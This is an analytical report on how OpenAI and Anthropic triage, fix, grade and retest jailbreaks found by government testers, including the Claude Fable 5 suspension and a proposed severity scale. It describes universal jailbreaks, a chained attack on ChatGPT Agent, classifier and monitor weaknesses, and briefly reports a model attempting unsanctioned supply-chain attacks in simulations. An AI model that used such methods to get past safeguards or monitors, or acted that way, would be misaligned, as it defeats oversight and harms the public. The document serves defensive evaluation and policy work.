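The ChatGPT Agent case also raises the question of when to report a flaw that seems harmless. OpenAI says CAISI reported the attacks immediately, but doesn't say whether CAISI had mentioned the two software flaws before finding a way to exploit them. A working attack is hard for a busy security team to ignore, but the flaws stay open while the tester develops it. Testers who speak to the developer every week can mention a suspicious flaw at the next meeting and keep working on the attack.

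The developer sorts, or triages, the reports. Besides those from government testers, OpenAI's team handles jailbreaks from social media, customers' conversations and a programme that pays outsiders for them. Many reports turn out to be minor. In one campaign on ChatGPT Agent, biology specialists made 179 submissions, and 16 exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. OpenAI patched some of the 16 and decided that its policy allowed the rest. For GPT-5, two outside groups reported 47 findings about planted instructions, and OpenAI counts 10 notable issues among them.

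OpenAI doesn't break down UK AISI's reports in the same way. It says that some led to each of the three kinds of fix, but doesn't say whether any led to no fix. A government tester who disagrees with how the company sorted a report can raise it at the next meeting and check in the next round of testing whether the weakness is still there.

### Fixing one jailbreak or a whole class

Anthropic says its response to a jailbreak depends on how widely the jailbreak is known, how well it works, how many requests it works on, what a fix would take, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. A jailbreak that is already circulating needs a quick patch, even a crude one, but a private report from a government tester may leave time for a better fix.

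A quick patch can cover more than the exact wording of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic uses a language model to write many variations on the jailbreak and then trains a classifier on them. The company says this takes 30 to 40 minutes, plus an hour or two of evaluation, although deploying the new classifier can take days.

To test the method, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date. It trained a classifier on variations of the older half, then ran it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier also blocked harmless material somewhat more often. On a set of difficult biology questions, the rate of wrongful blocks rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

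The fall in successful attacks is impressive, but the new classifier faced an easier test than it would in real use. Red-teamers had written the newer prompts before the classifier existed, so they had not tried to get around it, whereas a real attacker would. In earlier work on hijacking, red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI wrote new attacks specifically for a Claude model that resisted known attacks well. CAISI reports that the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one.

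Some weaknesses come from a safeguard's design, and more training examples will not remove them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic's older system used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the answer classifier had no access to the request. It could therefore miss disguised answers that look innocent unless the reader knows what the user asked. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request.

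This may be the restructuring that Anthropic described in September 2025, since the classes of attack are very similar. But Cunningham and colleagues attribute the discovery to their own additional testing. They thank both institutes for attacking various versions of the system but don't credit them with the idea for the redesign.

The redesign seems to have worked. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the old system and eight in about 993,000 attempts on three versions of the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about 19 in the new system. Luck is unlikely to explain that difference, although the researchers changed the questions and the rewards along the way. The result for the first new version alone could easily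 be luck, because red-teamers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts and would have found only about four at the old rate.

The first version of the new design used about 50% more computing power than the old system, which matters when every conversation passes through it. Later versions used a much less demanding check to decide which conversations needed the full classifier, and this cut the computing power to under 4% of what the old system used. Expert red-teamers working outside Anthropic's reward programme still found some universal jailbreaks in one of the later versions, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

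It therefore makes sense to patch a reported jailbreak at once, and to start a redesign if variations keep getting through or if the safeguard lacks information it needs. Anthropic doesn't say whether it patched the encoded jailbreak while it was restructuring its safeguards. If it didn't, the jailbreak could have kept working for weeks or months.

The choice is easier with a configuration error. If harmful material can leave the product by a route that bypasses moderation, engineers can apply moderation to that route too. The monitor may still make mistakes, but attackers can no longer avoid it just by using that route.

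### Missing dates and numbers

OpenAI's one business day is the only fix time in either company's post. To judge how quickly a developer responds, an outsider would need to know when the testers reported each weakness, when the company finished the fix, and whether the product was on sale in between. Neither company gives those dates. Anthropic says the institutes found weaknesses both before and after release but doesn't say which were found when, so readers can't tell which affected customers. In its September post, OpenAI doesn't follow up on the jailbreak that beat every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, which it had described in August as still being patched.

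The counts are also hard to combine. OpenAI reported seven universal attacks in July and more than a dozen vulnerability reports in September, without saying whether the reports include the seven attacks. Anthropic gave no total. In its review of the year, UK AISI wrote that its biosecurity testing with the two companies had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities". It could have found about as many at Anthropic as at OpenAI, but one report can describe several vulnerabilities, and the review may include some from after September.

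Companies have good reasons to keep the details of an attack private, but those reasons don't apply to most of the missing figures. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the date a company received a report or the number of days it took to fix the weakness.

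## Grading how serious a finding is

How quickly a developer should fix a weakness depends on how much harm it could do. Ten days would be slow for a universal jailbreak already circulating online, but reasonable for a trick that unlocks something anyone could find with a search engine. Severity also affects which report an engineer opens first, how long a tester should keep the finding private, and whether officials have grounds to step in.

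In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the AI industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Developers therefore had no common standard for deciding which findings to deal with first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. Anthropic had a particular reason to raise this, since the US government had just restricted the company's two newest models over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

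### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts, so it was important that Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from accessing those abilities.

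According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak. The bypass that led to the suspension came from researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

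After learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

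Officials have said little publicly about their reasons for the order. It cited national security authorities, but Anthropic says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak to the company only orally. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* attributes the order to fear that attackers could get offensive hacking help from a jailbroken Fable 5. That is probably right, but it doesn't explain why this jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

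Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Johnson reported for CyberScoop that Anthropic and the Commerce Department both described the outcome as an agreement. Bove (2026) called it "a fragile truce" in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

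Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases (CyberScoop reports 99.9%). The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Fable 5 then passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards before the controls were lifted. The only public account of its verdict is Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers agree both sets are "extraordinarily strong".

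If CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, it was praising the same defences whose failure had led the government to restrict the model. These positions are compatible, because very strong safeguards can still have a small weakness. But someone then has to judge how serious the weakness is, and the two sides had no agreed way to do that.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Outsiders can't repeat these tests without Amazon's report, but the government could have.

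Anthropic's account changed somewhat over the 18 days. On 12 June it described a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and a technique that "essentially" meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. In the version of the statement that Willison copied on the first evening, Anthropic said it had reviewed "the report". In the later version, it said it had reviewed a report that it believes was the basis of the order. Anthropic therefore may not have been certain that it had seen the same evidence as the government when it first disputed the severity of the jailbreak.

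The exploit code also seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that the technique involved only routine defensive work. In early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. Finding flaws that other models can already find counts as "low-risk dual use", and the classifiers block much of it only as a margin of safety. Exploit development counts as "high-risk dual use", which they should stop. Most of what Amazon got from the model therefore belongs in the low-risk category, but the one demonstration seems to belong in the high-risk one. Anthropic could fairly answer that a demonstration Haiku 4.5 can write is of little use to an attacker, but that wouldn't show that the safeguard worked as intended.

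Another gap in the weaker-models argument is that it covers only what Fable 5 produced for Amazon, which may be less than the technique could have produced on harder code or with more attempts. An official could reasonably worry about that because Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its posts don't describe any attempt to push the technique further.

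Anthropic's objection to the recall itself is stronger. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that withdrew models over them would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Officials might reply that they can't wait for a perfect process when a model is already on sale to hundreds of millions of people. An agreed scale would have helped here too, because officials could have set out in advance which jailbreaks justify acting within hours.

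### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's July post included an early draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. Its partners in the work include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Quartz reported, and Anthropic says the government also gave feedback. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. A scorer rates each one on four axes:

| Axis | What the scorer asks | Scores low | Scores high |
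|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
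| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 flaws in a program, but only three are real. An attacker who can't tell which three gains little, so the scorer gives a lower score for capability gain even if the jailbreak took no skill.

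The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

Anthropic's examples at the two extremes are fairly uncontroversial. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless example of a common database attack, of the kind found in beginners' tutorials, gets CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

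Scorers can use their judgement to raise the level but never to lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other open findings. CAISI's chained attack on ChatGPT Agent shows why the last reason matters.

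The rule about raising scores also makes up for a weakness in adding them. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and breadth and 2 for ease and discoverability, while another scores 2 for capability gain and breadth and 1 for the rest. Both total 6 and get the same level, even though the first is a weak trick that many people could use and the second is a more powerful one that few people could. A developer might want to block the first by tonight and spend a month redesigning a classifier for the second. The level alone doesn't show this difference, so the people handling the report should see all four scores.

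The draft gives a technique a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, apparently even when someone else could easily find it. Government testers, whose agreements presumably require confidentiality, therefore lower the score of their own finding by keeping quiet, and perhaps delay its fix. But a criminal could still find the same technique independently. It would be better to score how long another skilled person would need to find it, and to consider the report's confidentiality only when deciding how much time there is for a fix.

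### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in the widely used software Log4j. About a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in November 2021, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, and Log4j's maintainers released a patch that December.

The same model behavior can receive different grades depending on what other tools can do at the time. If a jailbroken AI model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have, the attacker would have gained a way into a large part of the internet, and the jailbreak would have scored high. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, every security scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

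This seems right as a measure of added danger, and it fits what the industry had already written about hacking more generally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an advanced capability today may become commonplace defensive practice later. But this measure has some odd consequences.

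A severity score needs a date because it can fall even if the developer does nothing. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in March could be CJS-1 by December because other models have caught up. A company that was slow to fix it could then cite the December score in its defense.

Another company's poor safeguards can also bring a score down. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The draft leaves open whether the "existing tools" in the comparison include a jailbroken Grok. If they do, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could score low partly because xAI's safeguards are weak.

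An attacker who can get the same help elsewhere for $300 gains little from a jailbreak of Fable 5, so the low score is defensible. However, a government tester also wants to know whether the company's safeguards work, because the next model may have abilities that no other model has. A jailbreak that is harmless today could give attackers access to those abilities in six months, so it makes sense to report and fix even some CJS-0 findings if the fix is easy.

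### Scoring Amazon's finding

Anthropic hasn't published a CJS score for Amazon's jailbreak, and some of the facts needed to score it are missing. But a rough score is still possible.

**Capability gain** is zero or close to it if Anthropic's tests are right, because weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration. A scorer who thought the technique would also have worked on harder code would score it higher.

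**Breadth** looks low. The technique found several vulnerabilities, so it avoids the zero that the draft gives to techniques that work on only one. But it seems to have unlocked only one kind of task, reading code for flaws, plus one demonstration. Anthropic's description mentions one codebase, and if Amazon's researchers didn't try others, the breadth is unknown.

**Ease of weaponization** could be fairly high. If the technique was little more than asking the model to read some code and fix it, an attacker would need little prompting skill. But a list of flaws isn't an attack, and the model wrote exploit code for only one of them. The number of attempts isn't public.

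**Discoverability** is harder to score. The government acted on the report within three days of the launch, so the technique can't have taken months to find unless Amazon's researchers had earlier access. An ordinary programmer might also make the same request by accident. This suggests a high score, although the draft's confidentiality rule could reduce it to zero for as long as Amazon kept the details private. Anthropic then described the general idea in its public statement on 12 June, which can only have made the technique easier to find.

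By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring at CJS-0 regardless of ease and discoverability. If a government scorer gave it 1 for capability gain, the points for ease and discoverability would count in full, and the jailbreak might be rated low or medium. A small disagreement about capability gain can therefore have a large effect on the rating. The public facts don't seem to support a rating of CJS-4, though officials may have had evidence that they haven't released.

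If the scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides would probably still have disagreed, but about a narrower question. They could have run Amazon's prompts and some harder ones on several models and compared the results. That would probably have taken days, and they could have done most of it before the government imposed controls on a product in use around the world.

A severity scale doesn't determine how anyone should respond to a score, though. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Neither Anthropic nor the government has proposed a severity level at which officials may restrict a model, which was the issue in June.

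The response to Amazon's finding also doesn't match its likely score. Anthropic retrained a classifier to block a jailbreak that its own scale would probably class as informational, and accepted that more requests would be wrongly blocked. It had good commercial reasons, since it wanted its models back on sale, but the risk to the public doesn't seem to have determined how many more wrongful blocks its users face.

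### Comparison with the standard score for software flaws

The draft borrows its approach from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used for nearly two decades. CVSS scores each flaw from 0 to 10 so that the people responding can quickly see how severe it is. According to a summary by Intigriti, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams, owns the system, which is now in version 4.0.

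CVSS rates a flaw, while CJS rates the extra help that an attacker gets from the model. For example, IBM lists Log4Shell's CVSS score as 10, the maximum, and a server that still runs the old software is as exposed now as it was in 2021. But a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is CJS-0.

Government testers would therefore need both. CVSS suits the ordinary software bugs they find in AI products, such as the two in ChatGPT Agent. Intigriti similarly argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings but is a poor fit for AI safety. A jailbreak usually leaves the system itself unaffected, and the harm comes later and elsewhere, when someone uses the answer.

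American federal agencies used CVSS scores for years to set deadlines for patching, and many companies followed them. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random, because attackers never target most of the flaws rated severe. The US cyber-defence agency, CISA, has since replaced CVSS as the basis for its deadlines with a decision tree that includes factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. Security teams can also use a separate score that estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

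CJS does a little better here than CVSS because it has an axis for discoverability, which affects how likely an attack is. It has no axis for whether anyone is using the jailbreak, although developers of closed models could often check this in their logs. It also leaves out what the jailbroken model can do. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that could be trivial in a customer-service chatbot but disastrous in an agent with control of a company's live systems. A developer can't know how every customer has set up its model, so customers have to do some of this assessment themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

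### Developers grading their own weaknesses

An obvious objection to the scale is that companies are writing it to grade their own models. The timing strengthens this objection. On 12 June Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that other models could do the same thing, and less than three weeks later it proposed a scale that automatically gives a finding the lowest grade if that is true.

Developers also grade the findings themselves, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have reasons to grade them low. Companies like to say that their models have withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. A written record of a serious weakness might also help someone sue them later. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, reports that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves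 when to update safeguards. Companies also use different criteria, mostly unpublished, so one may consider a jailbreak minor that another gives its highest severity grade.

Published safety frameworks don't fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies' safety practices, found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

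The part of the objection about drafting has decent replies. Developers know the most about how jailbreaks work, and a public scale is much easier to criticise than the private ones it would replace. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the project even though they are critical of the companies. The idea behind capability gain is also sound regardless of who benefits from it, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. The main danger is that the drafters will settle details in their own favour, such as whether jailbroken rival models count as existing tools.

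A company can play down a weakness despite the ban on lowering a score, because it also chooses the four scores that make up the total. If it wants a low level, it can give a low score for capability gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count each such case in its published statistics. In the longer term they want an outside clearinghouse to do the grading.

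Government testers already have some of the independence this requires. CAISI and UK AISI can try a jailbreak on several companies' models, which gives them most of what they need to judge capability gain. They could put their own four scores in each report and ask the company to explain any it changes. If the two sides still disagree, they could publish both levels without revealing anything useful about the attack. An institute might hesitate to insist on a high score for fear of losing access, but having to score every finding by the same published rules would reduce that pressure.

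Governments can get severity wrong too, and they may have their own reasons to overstate it. If Anthropic's account of June is accurate, officials treated a minor jailbreak as an emergency, which counts against leaving the grading to the state. So does the government's poor explanation of its decision. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, proposes a scoring system owned by a body outside government and the AI developers, preferably one such as OWASP. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, is already developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, along with people from NIST, the NSA and Anthropic. Some software vendors rate their own flaws even though FIRST owns CVSS, so neutral ownership wouldn't settle who does the grading, but it would make self-serving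 grades easier to spot.

### Proposals since July, and biological misuse

By November the effort had moved beyond Anthropic and its partners. The Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware). These criteria are very close to three of the axes in the July draft, so the proposal looks like a successor to it. An industry-wide scale would help with the problem of companies using different criteria. It would do less about the conflict of interest, because the forum's members are the developers.

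*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from the same month, would instead have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would apply to whole models and determine which safeguards each one needs. They wouldn't indicate how urgently a developer should fix a particular jailbreak, but they could be used alongside a scale that does. A jailbreak of a model in the top hazard class would then deserve a faster response than the same jailbreak of a model in a lower class.

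Both CJS and the executive order's clearinghouse deal with cybersecurity, but much of what UK AISI found in 2025 concerned biological weapons. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent scale for those findings. What exists measures something else:

- The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) discusses the point at which a model's biological abilities call for extra protection. It concerns the model, and a jailbreak could be mild or severe on either side of that point.
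- Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's biological safeguards. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, tested in November 2026, it was 6.2%. This is useful for comparing companies but says little about how bad any one success was.
- 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* comes closest. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and scores them from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the answers are. One of its test cases is about a biological weapon.

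0DIN's score rises when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. CJS has no axis for this, and its capability gain score might even fall if every model gives the same help. The number of affected vendors is one of the most useful things for a government institute to know when deciding which companies to warn.

Developers have their own measures, such as OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk and Anthropic's test with eight dangerous questions. Both companies also run bounty programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks, where they grade submissions by criteria that participants can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish these criteria and suggest basing them on existing standards such as BioTIER where possible.

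Adapting CJS to biology would take more than changing the examples. To check a hacking jailbreak, a tester can run the code and give the same task to other models. Checking whether biological instructions work could mean making something dangerous in a laboratory, so graders have to rely on the opinions of experts, who may disagree. Help with finding a software flaw is also of little use once everyone has patched it, but people can't be protected from a pathogen in the same way. A biological jailbreak may therefore stay dangerous long after the information has become easier to find, and a scale that cut its score to zero at that point could be badly wrong.

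## Checking whether the fix works

A developer could honestly tell a government tester that it has fixed a weakness after making any of several changes, and each needs a different test. In the homework-tutor example, the company might block only the pupil's exact wording, or block rewordings of it as well. It might stop the tutor from handing over a finished essay however the pupil asks. Or it might leave the trick working and rely on spotting the pupils who use it.

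### What "fixed" can mean

| What the developer claims | A test that would support it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reported jailbreak no longer works | Replay it many times on the released product | A small rewording gets through |
| Close variants don't work either | Try rewordings that the developer hasn't seen | A different trick of the same kind gets through |
| The whole class of attack is blocked | Give skilled testers who know about the fix plenty of time to find another attack of that kind | Better testers, or the same ones with more time, find one |
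| The attack works, but the company will probably catch the attacker | Run it from ordinary accounts without warning the staff who look for misuse | The attacker gets what they need before anyone acts |

When testers replay a jailbreak to check a fix, a few failed attempts prove little. If the jailbreak used to work half the time, it would fail five times in a row about 3% of the time even if nobody had changed anything. Twenty failures in a row are better evidence, but at the usual 95% confidence they are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. An attacker who can keep trying would soon get through at that rate. Bringing that upper limit down to 1% takes about 300 straight failures, which is tedious by hand but easy to script.

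Testers need some attack variants that the developer hasn't already trained its safeguards on. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in the company's fixed set of jailbreak tests came from an AI attacker that was kept out of the model's training. A model that had only learned to recognise its training attacks should do noticeably worse on that half.

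A claim to have blocked a whole class of attacks is the hardest to test, because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Its meaning also depends on who defines the class. A developer that defines the class narrowly after reading the report can truthfully say it has blocked the class while a closely related attack still works.

The claim about catching attackers is more plausible for long projects than for single questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that serious hacking with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn would need exponentially more effort as the turns added up. OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of a deliberately hard set of hacking examples. At that rate, an attacker who needed ten forbidden answers would get all ten past the monitor about once in 13 million tries if its misses were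 independent. They aren't independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because whatever fooled the monitor once will probably fool it again. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and then for GPT-5.6.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix that UK AISI couldn't verify

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak when it tested the model's safeguards against malicious hacking. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop. It produced forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent over many turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final ones worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem.

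UK AISI also described the case on its own website. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, which summarises that page, gives the same sequence of jailbreak, updates and configuration problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model was by then available in ChatGPT and to software developers. The public was therefore using a model whose safeguards the institute had broken once and hadn't been able to recheck.

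OpenAI doesn't explain the configuration problem. The test version might have lacked one of the safeguards or included an older classifier. In either case, the tests would have revealed little about the released product, whether the attacks failed or succeeded, so UK AISI was right to report that it couldn't tell whether the fix worked.

In the same system card, OpenAI says that its final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from other outside red-teamers' campaigns against the hacking safeguards. That doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak, so it doesn't supply the missing verification. OpenAI may well have replayed UK AISI's attack itself, since that was the obvious thing to do after the updates, but it doesn't report a result.

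Replaying a known jailbreak should take much less time than finding it did, so the institute could probably have done this most basic check within a day once OpenAI had corrected the configuration. Neither OpenAI's card nor the two press reports mention a second attempt.

### GPT-5.6 and the jailbreaks in every round

As in 2025, the institute and OpenAI worked in rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6, which the company released in July 2026. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning, as before, and also the classifiers' labels in real time.

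OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing. The testers often needed only hours to find one. Some jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. The jailbroken model seemed to do as well as usual on public hacking benchmarks.

OpenAI writes that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported by UK AISI", and that UK AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI is therefore claiming that the reported jailbreaks, and perhaps close variants, no longer work. UK AISI evidently doesn't believe that OpenAI has blocked the whole class.

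If every round turned up a universal jailbreak, so did the last one before launch, and OpenAI must have made its final fixes after that. Unless UK AISI rechecked them separately, which OpenAI doesn't mention, the institute never attacked the version that the public received. One more round might have ended the same way. The two sides could instead agree in advance on when to stop, for example after a round of 100 hours in which the testers find nothing. OpenAI doesn't say how long each round took, so readers can't tell whether the jailbreaks were becoming harder to find.

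The best-documented retest in the GPT-5.6 card is of an attack that OpenAI found itself. The company ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard data-centre chip. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks:

- With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely affected its abilities.
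- With the original safeguards running, the attack solved 10% of the tasks.
- After OpenAI added more protection, it solved none.

This is a good way to retest, because it measures what an attacker could get done rather than whether the model sounded unwilling. But it replays only one attack, and OpenAI claims only that the rate fell to zero "for this attack".

UK AISI's testers, often working for a few hours, kept finding universal jailbreaks in a system that OpenAI was also searching with large-scale automated testing. They may have found some of these in earlier versions with weaker safeguards, so the human and automated results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a developer shouldn't treat an automated search that finds no jailbreaks as a substitute for testing by outside experts.

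OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. UK AISI's few hours fall short of that aim, but its privileged access makes the comparison unfair to OpenAI. The institute could help settle whether OpenAI meets its aim by asking a second team, with only ordinary access, to find a universal jailbreak from scratch.

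### Results for newer models

Government safeguard test results for more recent models are scarce. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes its own jailbreak testing, a biology test by SecureBio, and work by four private red-teaming organisations. The card doesn't list any safeguard tests by UK AISI or CAISI. Before the release, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra's capabilities, which is different from testing its safeguards.

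UK AISI tested Astra before release, but with its hacking classifiers switched off, to see which unsanctioned attacks the model would attempt if nothing intervened (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The institute's December tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network also ran with safeguards disabled, and it warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The results are useful for judging how much damage a working jailbreak could do, but not how hard it would be to find one.

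As of late October, UK AISI's blog had no post on how well the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable models or Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 resist attack. The lack of a post doesn't mean governments haven't tested a model, because developers sometimes publish the findings themselves. OpenAI published UK AISI's GPT-5.6 results in its system card, and CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards is public only because Anthropic reported it.

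For Astra, we therefore have to rely mostly on OpenAI's own retests. Two days before the release, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was making sure its safeguards still covered all the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, presumably including UK AISI's. The results in its system card are good but narrower than that. OpenAI found no material regressions on the old jailbreaks "evaluated", which may not be all of them. The previously reported hacking jailbreaks didn't lead to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Systematic variations on established attacks produced no successful exploits either.

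By OpenAI's account, the old jailbreaks and their variants were mostly under control, but new automated searches found more jailbreaks that got help with exploit development. OpenAI added defences against these and was still testing those defences when it published the card. ExploitBench is also a demanding test, so OpenAI's summary wouldn't show a jailbreak that gave a competent hacker useful help without producing a complete exploit.

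### When the launch date comes before the retest

If a fix is still unverified as the launch date approaches, the developer can delay the launch, release the model to fewer people, or release it to everyone and continue testing.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, according to its announcement. Delay is the safest choice for the public if nobody else is about to release something equally dangerous. But the company loses sales, and people who would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software have to wait. How long the delay has to be depends on what the developer wants to check. A new round of red-teaming could take weeks, while replaying the reported jailbreaks might take a day. Even a developer that can't wait weeks should be able to wait a day, especially to check the fix for a universal jailbreak that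 experts found in six hours.

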